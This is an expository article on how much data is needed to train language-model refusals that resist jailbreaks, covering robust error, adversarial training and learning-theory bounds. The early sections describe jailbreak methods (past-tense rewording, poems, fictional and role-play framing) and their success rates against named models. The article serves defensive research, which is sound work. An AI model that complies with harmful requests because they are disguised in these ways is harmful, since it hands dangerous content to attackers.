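# How much data it takes to train refusals that hold up under attack

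## Refusal as a learning problem, and how its cost is counted

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers give the model refusals to imitate, train it on people's preferences between answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers they want. A jailbreak is an input written to make the trained model comply with a harmful request. (Prompt injection, text that tries to make a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise, is a related problem that researchers measure separately.) An attacker can word a request in far more ways than a developer can include in training. How much data dependable refusal requires is therefore a question for learning theory, the branch of mathematics that relates the number of examples a learner sees to the errors it makes later.

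A user who wants an email that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords can ask for it outright, ask how fraudsters wrote such emails in the past, or ask for a fictional scene in which a character writes one. The harm is the same whenever the answer contains a usable email, but a model that refuses the direct request may still answer the other two.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested the effect of rewording 100 harmful requests in the past tense. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of the requests when asked directly and 57% when each was reworded once. When each request was reworded twenty times, GPT-4o complied with at least one version of 88% of them. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, turned 1,200 harmful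 requests into poems and sent both versions to 25 models. Unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for the original requests to 43.07% for the poems. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that single prompts using fictional frames had high success across leading models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models whose parameters anyone can download and found role-play among the most effective types of attack.

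The size of the failure varies widely between developers. In the poetry experiment, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.90% to 72.04% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2.11% to 5.24% for Anthropic's. So refusal of a plain request can carry over to a disguised version, but it isn't guaranteed to.

*Jailbroken* (2023) traces such failures to two causes. One is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to understand language from a vast body of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower one, so it can understand disguised requests that its refusal training never covered. The other is competing objectives, where training to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with training to be safe. An experiment in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests why a plain refusal is so easy to learn. Training a model on one fixed apology looked much like training it on one fixed, unrelated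 sentence. The model was fitting a constant output, and little in that task requires it to learn what makes a request harmful.

### Standard error, robust error and sample complexity

Suppose for the moment that a model h does only two things with an input x: refuse or comply. Let y be the correct choice. The training distribution D gives the probability of each pair (x, y), and the theory assumes that the training examples and the later test cases are independent draws from it. Standard error is the share of unaltered inputs on which the model chooses wrongly:

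err(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Now add an attacker. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, write U(x) for the attack set, meaning all the altered versions of x that the attacker may choose from. Robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one member of that set causes a mistake:

err_U(h) = Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

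Robust error equals standard error when U(x) contains only x, and is at least as high when U(x) also contains other inputs. It can be much higher, because the altered inputs may be so rare under D that they barely affect standard error, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

Benchmarks usually report a less strict measure than robust error. The "Resilience Gap" of Maple and colleagues is the share of safe responses to plain prompts minus the share of safe responses to disguised versions of the same prompts. It averages over only the disguises they used, and it can be negative, as it was for three of their eight models, which gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised prompts than to the plain ones. Robust error can't be lower than the error on plain prompts if the attack set includes the plain prompt.

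Sample complexity puts a number on the data. Choose a target error ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples m for which a learning method A, given a random sample S of m examples, satisfies

Pr[ err_U(A(S)) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, collecting data and training a model would yield a robust error of 1% or less at least 95% of the time. The confidence level 1 − δ is needed because any one sample may happen to miss something important. Replacing err_U with err gives the ordinary, non-robust version.

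The formula above applies when some available model has no robust error. When every available model has some, Montasser and colleagues require the learner's robust error to come within ε of the best model's. They also require an m that works for every possible D, whereas Schmidt and colleagues prove that robust learning can need more data for particular distributions. Experiments on language models cannot cover every distribution, so they measure the error that results from training on the data available.

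### What a 1% success rate can hide

Those experiments usually measure attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of attacked requests that at least one attempt breaks. Suppose a tester disguises each of 100 harmful requests in 20 ways, and 20 of the 2,000 disguised versions (1%) succeed. The share of breakable requests is 1% if all 20 successes come from the same request, and 20% if they come from 20 different requests. In general, with k disguises per request and a share p of successful attempts, the breakable share lies between p and kp (capped at 100%). If each attempt in the example independently had a 1% chance of success, the expected breakable share would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

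In practice, successful attacks tend to cluster on the same requests. In the GPT-4o experiment, a single rewording got the model to comply with 57% of requests. If every try had the same 57% chance of working on each request, twenty tries would have worked on practically all of them, but the model still refused 12 of the 100.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates mostly count requests where at least one try succeeded, not the share of tries that succeeded. The number of tries per request varies widely. In one comparison they describe, one method got 392 tries per request and the other got one. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. Robust error is the limiting case, in which every member of U(x) is tried.

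### Adversarial training

The standard recipe for lowering robust error is adversarial training: find attacks on the current model, train it to behave correctly on them, and repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum. In the notation used here, with θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a smooth penalty that grows as the model's output gets worse, the problem is

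minimise over θ: the average over D of [ the maximum over z in U(x) of L(θ, z, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging version of each input, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by adjusting the model so that even this version does little damage. A low enough value would be a guarantee against every attack in U(x), provided the search found the true maximum.

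In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on language models converted into classifiers, for instance to separate spam from ordinary email. In each round, they picked ordinary training examples at random and ran an attack program on them against the current model to get 200 new attacked examples. They added these to a pool of attacks from earlier rounds, drew 1,000 examples from the pool and the ordinary data combined, trained the model on those, and saved a copy. The next round started with new attacks against the updated model.

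For a model that writes text, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, set out the usual form. The trainer minimises

α · L_adv + (1 − α) · L_utility,

where L_adv is low when the model gives a refusal high probability after an attacked request, L_utility is low when it answers normal instructions well, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. There is a small mismatch here with the tidy min-max. The attack program looks for text that makes a particular compliant answer likely, while the trainer makes a particular refusal likely, so the two sides are no longer pulling on exactly the same quantity.

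### Four costs

The data needed to train a refusal can be measured in at least four ways: by the number of distinct harmful requests, the number of attacks per request, the compute used to find those attacks, or the compute used to train on them. The table compares the loop just described with an experiment in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained the finished model a little further) to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense.

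| Cost | Andriushchenko and Flammarion, whole run | Howe and colleagues, one round |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct requests or inputs | 50 | 200 |
| Attacks for each | about 8 (394 in all) | 1 |
| Finding the attacks | a language model rewords the request | a search against the current model for every example |
| Training | about 1,300 to 19,700 examples | 1,000 examples |

The wide range in the bottom row comes from varying the number of ordinary conversations, which were included to limit over-refusal (declining harmless requests). The same 394 refusals to attacks made up between 2% and 30% of the training set, so its total size varied fifteenfold.

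The m in the theorems corresponds only to the top row. It is the number of independent draws from D, so eight disguises of one request count as a single draw. The robust training rule that Montasser and colleagues analyse assumes the worst member of each U(x) is available, without counting the computation needed to find it. For language models, this search is often the most demanding part, and Fu and colleagues describe the search for long attack strings as heavy on both memory and time. Developers can do this search in advance by collecting red-team data, which consists of attack attempts by people or programs, for testing or training. Training can also require fewer examples but more compute. In the experiments of Howe and colleagues, larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation.

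Attackers also use compute to search for an attack that works, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by how much compute it takes to break a model. A defence that made each break take a hundred times as much compute, but left the share of breakable requests unchanged, would look good on this measure and worthless on one that counts only that share.

### Where refusal departs from the textbook

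Researchers developed these definitions for classifiers, mainly image classifiers, where U(x) is typically a small ball containing every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by no more than a set amount. The limit excludes changes that alter the right answer, such as replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, because those are not attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreaks have no obvious limit of this kind, because the harmful output should never appear, whatever the input. The past-tense question, the poem and the story share few words with the plain request. They belong in the same U(x) because of what the attacker gets from them, which no formula for distance between strings captures.

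The full attack set is also too large to list. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a string of just 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible values. The ball around an image is also far too large to list, but searching it seems to work. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same maximum loss. There is no comparable evidence for text, and both position papers reported in 2025 that people were still finding stronger attacks than programs could. Leaving aside errors in judging the answers, the measured rate of broken requests is therefore a lower bound on the robust error over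 the full attack set.

The formulas also assume that each request x has one correct label y, which stays the same for every version of the request in U(x). In practice the correct label can be unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities that a published test labels harmful, and judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Disguises add to the uncertainty, because a question about how a crime happened in the past is sometimes just a question about history, and a model that answers it in general terms has arguably made no mistake.

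Finally, the output is text, and usually a random sample of it. The same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and compliance on the next, so "h(z) ≠ y" needs a rule about how many tries count. It also needs a judge. Schwinn and colleagues point to the grey area between a refusal, a willing but wrong answer and a harmful one, and judges do disagree there: the 88% of requests broken on GPT-4o was the verdict of GPT-4, while a judge built on Llama-3 70B put it at 65% and a rule-based check at 73%. If α now stands for the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

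TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems, both truly broken half the time and both scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time. One comes out at 60% and the other at 46%, purely because the judge errs in different directions on their answers.

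## Why worst-case accuracy needs more data: two Gaussian classes

Nobody can calculate the sample complexity of refusal directly, because nobody can write down the distribution of harmful requests. Schmidt and colleagues instead studied how to tell apart two overlapping clouds of points, a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Even there, a classifier trained on enough data to make very few errors on ordinary inputs can have almost no protection against an attacker.

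### The model and its two bounds

Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Points labelled +1 scatter around a centre θ, and points labelled −1 scatter around −θ:

x = yθ + σg,

where g is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. Here θ belongs to the data; it does not stand for a model's parameters, as it did in the formula for adversarial training. Its length is √d, so a typical coordinate carries a signal of about 1. The noise in each coordinate is of order d^(1/4), which is much larger than 1 when d is large. A single coordinate therefore reveals very little about the label, but all of them together reveal a lot.

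The attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε, so U(x) contains every point whose coordinates each lie within ε of those of x. (From here to the end of the section, ε is the size of the shift and not a target error.)

One labelled example is enough, with high probability, for a standard error of 1% or less. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a list of weights w, then predicts the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of a new input's coordinates. To get robust error down to 1% for shifts of size ε up to 1/4, the learner can multiply each of a constant times ε²√d examples by its label and use the average as w. For shifts below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.

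The other bound covers every possible learning method. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is close to one half. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 does as well as that. Together the two bounds pin down the sample complexity n, up to a logarithm:

c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ C,

with c and C constants. More computing power or a cleverer model can't get round the lower bound, but prior knowledge can. The proof draws θ at random, so a learner that already had good information about θ could manage with less data.

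### How errors in the weights help an attacker

Suppose the learner averages n labelled examples. Its weights are then

w = θ + (σ/√n)g′,

the true centre plus estimation noise g′, which shrinks as n grows. For a new example, y(w·x) follows a normal distribution with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The classifier makes a mistake when y(w·x) is negative. Writing Q(t) for the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t,

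standard error = Q( w·θ / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

The attacker wants y(w·x) to be as low as possible. Shifting coordinate i by ε lowers it by at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker can choose the direction of each shift separately. The total damage is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights:

robust error = Q( (w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

Estimation noise affects the two formulas very differently. In w·θ, some weights are too high and others too low, so most of the noise cancels. The noise does make ‖w‖₂ larger, but the random noise in a new example doesn't tend to line up with the errors in the weights, whereas the attacker's shifts do. Nothing cancels in ‖w‖₁ because it sums absolute values, so a weight that is entirely estimation noise adds as much as an accurate weight of the same size.

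When noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack subtracts about 0.8εσd/√n from a signal of d. The signal remains larger than this loss only if n is greater than about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ is proportional to d^(1/4), the required n is proportional to ε²√d.

### A worked example

Let d = 10,000, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and set σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. Each shift is a twentieth of the ordinary noise in a coordinate. The table shows the two formulas with typical values substituted.

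| Examples | Signal, w·θ | Attack, ε‖w‖₁ | Noise, σ‖w‖₂ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,172 | 2,550 | 0.0044% | 53% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,333 | 1,837 | below 0.00001% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 6,100 | 1,528 | below 0.00001% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,380 | 1,346 | below 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

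After training on one example, 42% of the classifier's weights have the wrong sign, but it errs on fewer than one ordinary input in 20,000. Under attack, it is wrong slightly more than half the time. This robust error depends somewhat on which example is drawn, and is usually between about 45% and 60%. The attacker's shift changes the score by 10,172, while a shift of the same size in a random direction would typically change it by about 127, so testing the classifier on randomly perturbed inputs would not reveal the problem.

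The last row shows that a classifier with almost no robust error exists, so the robust error at n = 1 comes only from having too little data.

Four examples are hardly a burden, but the gap widens with d. Keep ε at 0.25 and σ at half of d^(1/4). One example still gives a standard error of 0.003% to 0.004% at every size below, while the number needed for a robust error under 1% keeps growing:

| Dimensions d | Noise σ | Examples for robust error under 1% |
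|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.8 | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 50 | 117 |

For very large d, multiplying the number of dimensions by 100 multiplies the number of examples by about 10, as the √d predicts.

The theorems are too loose to give numbers like these. The explicit lower bound applies when n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d), which is 0.02 examples at d = 10,000, so it rules nothing out. At d = 100,000,000 the limit is 1.06, just enough to rule out learning from a single example. The explicit upper bound is 64ε²√d, or 400 examples at d = 10,000, but its proof assumes so little noise that one example would be plenty. The theorems establish how the data requirement grows, but anyone who wants an actual number has to calculate it for the case at hand.

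### One fixed shift is enough

The proof of the lower bound uses a surprisingly simple attacker. Suppose θ was drawn from a standard normal distribution and the learner has seen n examples. The best estimate of θ is then

m = n/(n + σ²) × (the average of the labelled examples).

Given the training data, a new positive example follows a normal distribution centered at m, and a new negative example follows one of the same shape centered at −m. The attacker subtracts m from every positive example and adds m to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at the origin, so any classifier is wrong at least half the time.

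This attack is allowed only if no entry of m is larger than ε. A typical entry has size √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) times that size, which is why the lower bound contains a logarithm.

The attacker needs the training data to compute m, but not the trained classifier, and the same shift works for every input in a class. The bound therefore holds even against attackers who don't adapt to the model or to individual inputs. As Schmidt and colleagues point out, it also holds when there is no attacker and the two centres have drifted by up to ε per coordinate between training and use. The nearest equivalent for a language model might be one fixed jailbreak template pasted around every harmful request, but a theorem about Gaussian classes can't be used to estimate how much data it would take to resist one.

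Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that against the best classifier for two Gaussian classes, an attacker who adapts to each input does no more damage than one who shifts each class by a constant. If an attacker can turn a positive example and a negative example into the same point, a classifier can get at most one of them right. Matching as much of the two classes as possible in this way gives a lower bound on the robust error. For Gaussian classes, the best matching comes from shifting each class by a constant, and a linear classifier reaches the bound exactly. Adaptation still matters against a classifier with badly estimated weights, because the most damaging shift then depends on which weights are wrong.

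### When a better representation replaces data

Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model, in which clean inputs are about as hard to classify as before, and found that robustness requires a very different amount of extra data. Each coordinate of a clean input is either +1 or −1. Coordinate i equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise, where τ is about d^(−1/4). One training example again gives an error of 1% or less on clean inputs.

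A learner restricted to linear classifiers needs many more examples to be robust here, on the order of ε²d / log d. Linear classifiers can only resist attacks with ε up to about τ, and at that ε the requirement is again roughly √d / log d. Above ε = 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, no matter how much data it is trained on.

The extra data is unnecessary if the classifier rounds its input before applying the weights, replacing each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 if it is negative. Clean coordinates are exactly +1 or −1, so a shift smaller than 1 never changes a sign, and rounding recovers the original input. Robust error then equals standard error, and one example is enough for any ε below 1.

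With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate points to the right label 60% of the time. If the weights come from a single example, an ordinary input scores about 400 on average, with a standard deviation of about 98, so the error rate without an attack is roughly 0.002%. Shifting each coordinate by 0.05 subtracts 500 from that score, which makes the classifier mislabel most inputs. With ε = 0.25 the attack subtracts 2,500. Even a classifier that used the true θ as its weights would then fail almost every time, because its average score is 2,000. With the thresholding step, robust error stays at 0.002% in both cases.

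Thresholding doesn't help with the Gaussian classes, because a coordinate there can take any value and a shift of 0.25 is indistinguishable from noise. The lower bound for that model applies to any learner, including one that uses thresholding.

So the right representation can reduce the data needed, here by a factor of about √d. But thresholding works only because its designer knows what clean inputs look like. In Schmidt and colleagues' image experiments, a thresholding layer helped with handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference for colour photographs. For refusal, the counterpart would be an internal representation that is the same for a harmful request and all its disguised versions. A model with that representation could learn to refuse from a few plain requests, while a model without it would need more examples.

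### Sharper bounds

The bounds above leave a logarithmic gap and depend on a particular choice of noise level. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, dropped most of the special assumptions. They allow noise of any shape, known or unknown, and let the attacker use any convex, symmetric set of shifts. They measure excess robust error, which is how far the learner's robust error is above the lowest any classifier could achieve.

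Let the attacker move the two class centres as close together as the rules allow, and let r be the remaining distance between them, measured in units of noise. The lowest possible robust error is Q(r/2). For large samples, the excess shrinks roughly as

e^(−r²/8) · d/n.

Dan and colleagues gave a fast method that achieves this rate and proved that no method can do substantially better across all problems with the same r. The same formula holds without an attacker, with r as the distance between the original centres, so an attack affects the rate as if the centres were closer together.

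The excess falls in proportion to 1/n, so if the robust rate is K times worse than the standard one, matching the standard excess takes K times as many examples. With noise of size 1 in every direction and an attacker who can move x by a total distance of ε, K is about e^(ε‖θ‖₂ − ε²/2). If ε‖θ‖₂ is no more than a constant, robustness multiplies the number of examples needed by only a constant. If ε‖θ‖₂ is of order log d, K can grow like a power of d, and if it is of order d, K can be exponential in d.

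In the worked example, the exponential gap between the robust and standard rates makes little practical difference. The attack lowers r from 40 to 30, which makes the robust rate about 10³⁸ times worse than the standard one, but the robust excess error also carries a factor of about 10⁻⁴⁹, so both excess errors are practically zero. The formula describes how fast the remaining avoidable error disappears in very large samples. The earlier calculation is more useful for estimating how many examples bring robust error down to 1%.

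Dan and colleagues also show that robust error depends on how the signal is spread across coordinates. Suppose σ = 1, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.06 per coordinate. In one problem, only one coordinate carries a signal, of size 6. In another, every coordinate carries a signal of 0.06. Without an attacker, both problems have the same lowest possible error, about one in a billion. An attacker can only reduce the 6 to 5.94, which barely raises the error, but can reduce every 0.06 to zero. No amount of data brings the robust error of the second problem below one half.

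When the noise is the same in every coordinate, the best robust classifier therefore gives zero weight to any coordinate whose signal is smaller than ε, and shrinks the other weights by ε. Plain averaging instead converges to the weights that are best for unaltered inputs. Unless those are also best under attack, as they are when all entries of θ have the same size, some excess robust error remains however large the sample. In a 50-dimensional simulation, the excess error of plain averaging levelled off above zero as the sample grew, while the new method, which subtracts the worst allowed shift from the estimated centre, kept improving.

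### When more data widens the gap

A classifier that ignores weak coordinates loses whatever accuracy they would have added on ordinary inputs. With more data, it identifies those coordinates more reliably and so ignores them more consistently. This is one way extra data can make a robust model look worse than a standard one.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied the gap between robust and standard models on unaltered inputs. For a single coordinate x with signal μ and label y, the loss is −y(wx), so training maximises the score y(wx), with the weight w limited to between −W and W. Robust training maximises wu − ε|w|, where u is the average of yx over the training examples and ε is the most an attacker can shift x. The solution is w = W if u is above ε, w = −W if u is below −ε, and w = 0 if |u| is smaller than ε.

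Where |u| is smaller than ε, the published formula mistakenly gives w its full size with the wrong sign, when w should be zero. Correcting this halves the gap that Chen and colleagues calculate but doesn't change the shape of the curve. The table uses the corrected weights, with μ = 1 and σ = 2, and gives the average score on unaltered inputs as a share of the highest possible score.

| Examples | Standard training | Robust training, ε = 0.5 | Robust training, ε = 1.5 |
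|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Against the weaker attacker, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.11 as the sample grows from 1 to 16 examples, then falls to 0.02 at 64. Both models improve throughout, but the standard one improves faster at first. When ε is greater than μ, the gap never closes. The robust model's score peaks at two examples and then falls towards zero, because more data establishes that the attacker can overwhelm the signal, so the learner stops using the coordinate.

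*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) describes three regimes for the robust model's loss on unaltered inputs. As training data increases, this loss always falls if the attacker is weak, eventually rises if the attacker is strong, and falls, rises and falls again if the attacker is of medium strength. The paper relies on the same formula. Correcting it leaves the strong regime in place but removes the medium one for this loss, which then falls steadily whenever ε is smaller than μ.

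Something like the medium regime does appear in their simulations with ordinary classification error, which don't depend on the formula. With μ = σ = 1, clean error fell with more data (after the third example) for ε up to 0.5, rose and then fell for ε between 0.7 and 1.0, and kept rising once ε exceeded the signal. For a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin between the classes, more data was already harmful at ε = 0.7, although the signal in each coordinate was 1. So the turning point depends on the model and the loss, and an attack weaker than the signal can reach it.

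A toy problem from Min and colleagues shows the cause of the harm. It has a row of columns, each containing a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. In any column that has not appeared in training, the classifier's boundary is at height zero and both points are classified correctly. When a positive point appears in the training set, robust training pushes the boundary in that column down to a distance ε below the point. If ε is greater than 2μ, the boundary ends up below the negative point too, and the classifier gets that point wrong. Each new column in the training set therefore adds one misclassified point, and clean error climbs towards one half. If ε is less than 2μ, clean error stays at zero however many examples are added.

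In this toy problem, and in the Gaussian one with ε greater than μ, no classifier can meet the training objective, because the attacker can move an example of one class into the middle of the other. More data then only makes the model fit this impossible objective more closely. The same could happen to refusals if the attack set around a harmful request included harmless questions.

But robust training can also lower clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs, even when the two goals don't conflict. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem in which the same predictor has the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. Adversarial training still had lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, only because it needed more examples to find that predictor. A failed search can't explain the gap, because the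 training loss is convex and so has no false minimum to get stuck in. In this problem, adding unlabelled examples removed the trade-off through robust self-training, in which a model labels the new examples itself and then trains on them robustly.

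## How the set of possible attacks changes what can be learned

The Gaussian results apply to one family of distributions, whereas PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is about how many examples are enough for any distribution D. That number depends on which classifiers the learner can choose from, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a given design. Robust PAC learning uses robust error instead, so the number could also depend on the attack set U(x). From here on, ε is again a target error, not the size of a shift.

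### VC dimension

Suppose every input is a point on a line, and each classifier complies with everything to the left of some cut-off and refuses everything else. Cut-offs can produce either answer on a single point, but on two points they can produce only three of the four possible patterns of answers, because no cut-off refuses the left point and complies with the right one. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points on which its classifiers can produce every pattern. It is 1 for cut-offs and d + 1 for linear classifiers on inputs with d coordinates.

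A finite VC dimension v is enough for ordinary learning. If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes, the number of examples needed is, up to a constant factor,

(v + log(1/δ)) / ε.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that the upper and lower bounds are both linear in v. If every classifier makes some mistakes, the learner aims to come within ε of the best one, and the ε in the formula becomes ε². The simple rule of choosing the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples nearly achieves this.

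### An error hidden in every attack set

A natural rule for robust learning is to choose the classifier with the fewest robust mistakes on the training examples. Adversarial training would do this if its search for attacks and its optimisation were both perfect. But Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that the rule can fail even when the class of classifiers has VC dimension 1 and contains one with no robust error. For the class they built, no number of examples is enough for the rule to work on every distribution.

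An example uses two harmful requests, x₁ and x₂, whose attack sets don't overlap, and four classifiers. The first classifier refuses everything. The second refuses everything except one secret disguise of x₁, and the third refuses everything except one secret disguise of x₂. The fourth allows one secret disguise of each request, both different from the ones the second and third allow.

To produce every pattern of answers on a pair of inputs, the class would need one classifier that complies with both and another that complies with only the first. The first input would then be an exception for both classifiers, but each exception belongs to only one, so the VC dimension is 1. Yet the four classifiers produce all four patterns of robust mistakes on x₁ and x₂. With n requests and 2ⁿ classifiers, the same construction gives all 2ⁿ patterns of robust mistakes, and the VC dimension is still 1.

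Now take 3m requests and keep only the classifiers with exceptions in exactly m of the attack sets. Pick 2m of the requests at random and let D draw evenly from those. One classifier has all its exceptions in the attack sets of the m requests that D never produces, so its robust error is zero. A learner with m examples sees at most half of the requests that D can produce. Whichever classifier it outputs has exceptions in m attack sets, and the learner can only guess which of the unseen requests D never produces. The robust error of its output averages at least 1/4. Joining such classes for every m gives a single class for which no sample size is enough.

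The argument applies to proper learners, which must output a member of the class. An improper learner can output something outside the class, such as a majority vote of its members. In this example, a vote of any three different classifiers refuses every disguise, because no two of them share an exception. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learning works for every class with finite VC dimension and every attack set. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound was about v·v*/ε, where v* is the dual VC dimension (the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped). The dual VC dimension can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, so for v = 10 the bound could be 2,047 times the ordinary one. For linear classifiers, v* is only proportional to v.

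### Counting the attacks

The bound improves if each attack set has at most k members, because m training examples then have at most mk attacked versions. A class with VC dimension v can label N inputs in at most about (eN/v)^v ways, where e is about 2.718, so it can produce at most about (emk/v)^v patterns of robust mistakes on the m examples. Once m exceeds a constant times v log k, this is fewer than the 2^m conceivable patterns. In effect, the attacker raises the VC dimension from v to at most about v log k, and the data requirement grows by a factor of roughly log k.

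An earlier bound grew like k log k, and Montasser and colleagues obtained roughly this dependence in 2019. Their proof needed an improper learner, but *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) notes that a later analysis achieved the same dependence with a single classifier chosen by the robust rule.

If an attacker may add any 20 tokens to a request, from a vocabulary of 100,000, then the number of possible attacks is k = 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰, and its natural logarithm is about 230. Each further token multiplies k by 100,000 but adds only 11.5 to the logarithm. Allowing 10¹⁰⁰ attacks therefore raises the bound on the data by a factor of only a few hundred.

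However, the learner must know whether a classifier fails on any of the 10¹⁰⁰ versions of each training example, too many to check one by one.

Proper learners can't always avoid the logarithmic dependence on k, the maximum number of disguises in each attack set. The construction with n requests needs 2^(n−1) separate disguises in each attack set, so it can include only about log₂ k requests, or 333 when k is 10¹⁰⁰.

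A learner can sometimes avoid needing the extra data by accepting a few failures. For a specially constructed class, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares a strict standard, which allows no failures, with one that lets the classifier fail on a share ρ of the allowed changes to each input. The strict standard takes about log(1/ρ) times as much data, or about 14 times as much when ρ is one in a million. The looser standard offers little protection against jailbreaks, though, because attackers search for those rare failures.

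### When adversarial training is enough

The simple robust rule works for linear classifiers. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) gave each classifier a third possible output, "always wrong", for inputs where the attacker can obtain either answer. They calculated the VC dimension from the patterns of mistakes. For linear classifiers on d-dimensional inputs, the VC dimension remains d + 1 when the attacker's possible shifts form a bounded, convex, symmetric set.

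The VC dimension can even fall. If the attacker can change some directions without limit, a robust classifier has to ignore them, and the VC dimension drops by one for each. With 10,000 coordinates, 100 of which the attacker fully controls, it drops from 10,001 to 9,901. Cullina and colleagues constructed other classes for which an attacker makes the VC dimension arbitrarily larger or smaller.

Learners often limit the size of a classifier's weights, which VC dimension ignores. Bounds based on such a limit use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can match random signs on the m training examples. Without an attack, these bounds may not involve the number of coordinates, d, but an attack can make d matter. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by r can lower a linear classifier's score by r‖w‖₁. If the learner limits ‖w‖₂ to 1, ‖w‖₁ can still be as large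 as √d, and the attack can add up to r√(d/m) to the Rademacher complexity. If the learner limits ‖w‖₁ to 1 instead, the attack adds at most r/√m, regardless of d.

### Majority votes that need no extra data

In August 2026, Montasser proved that a majority vote of robustly trained classifiers needs a number of examples that grows only linearly with v. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result in September and gave a sharper bound for the case where every classifier has some robust error. In both cases, the number of examples matches the ordinary formula up to a constant for every attack set, without the log k factor.

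The learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri takes every possible subset of the training examples, finds a classifier with no robust mistakes on each subset, and lets all these classifiers vote. (This is the version for classes that contain a perfectly robust classifier.)

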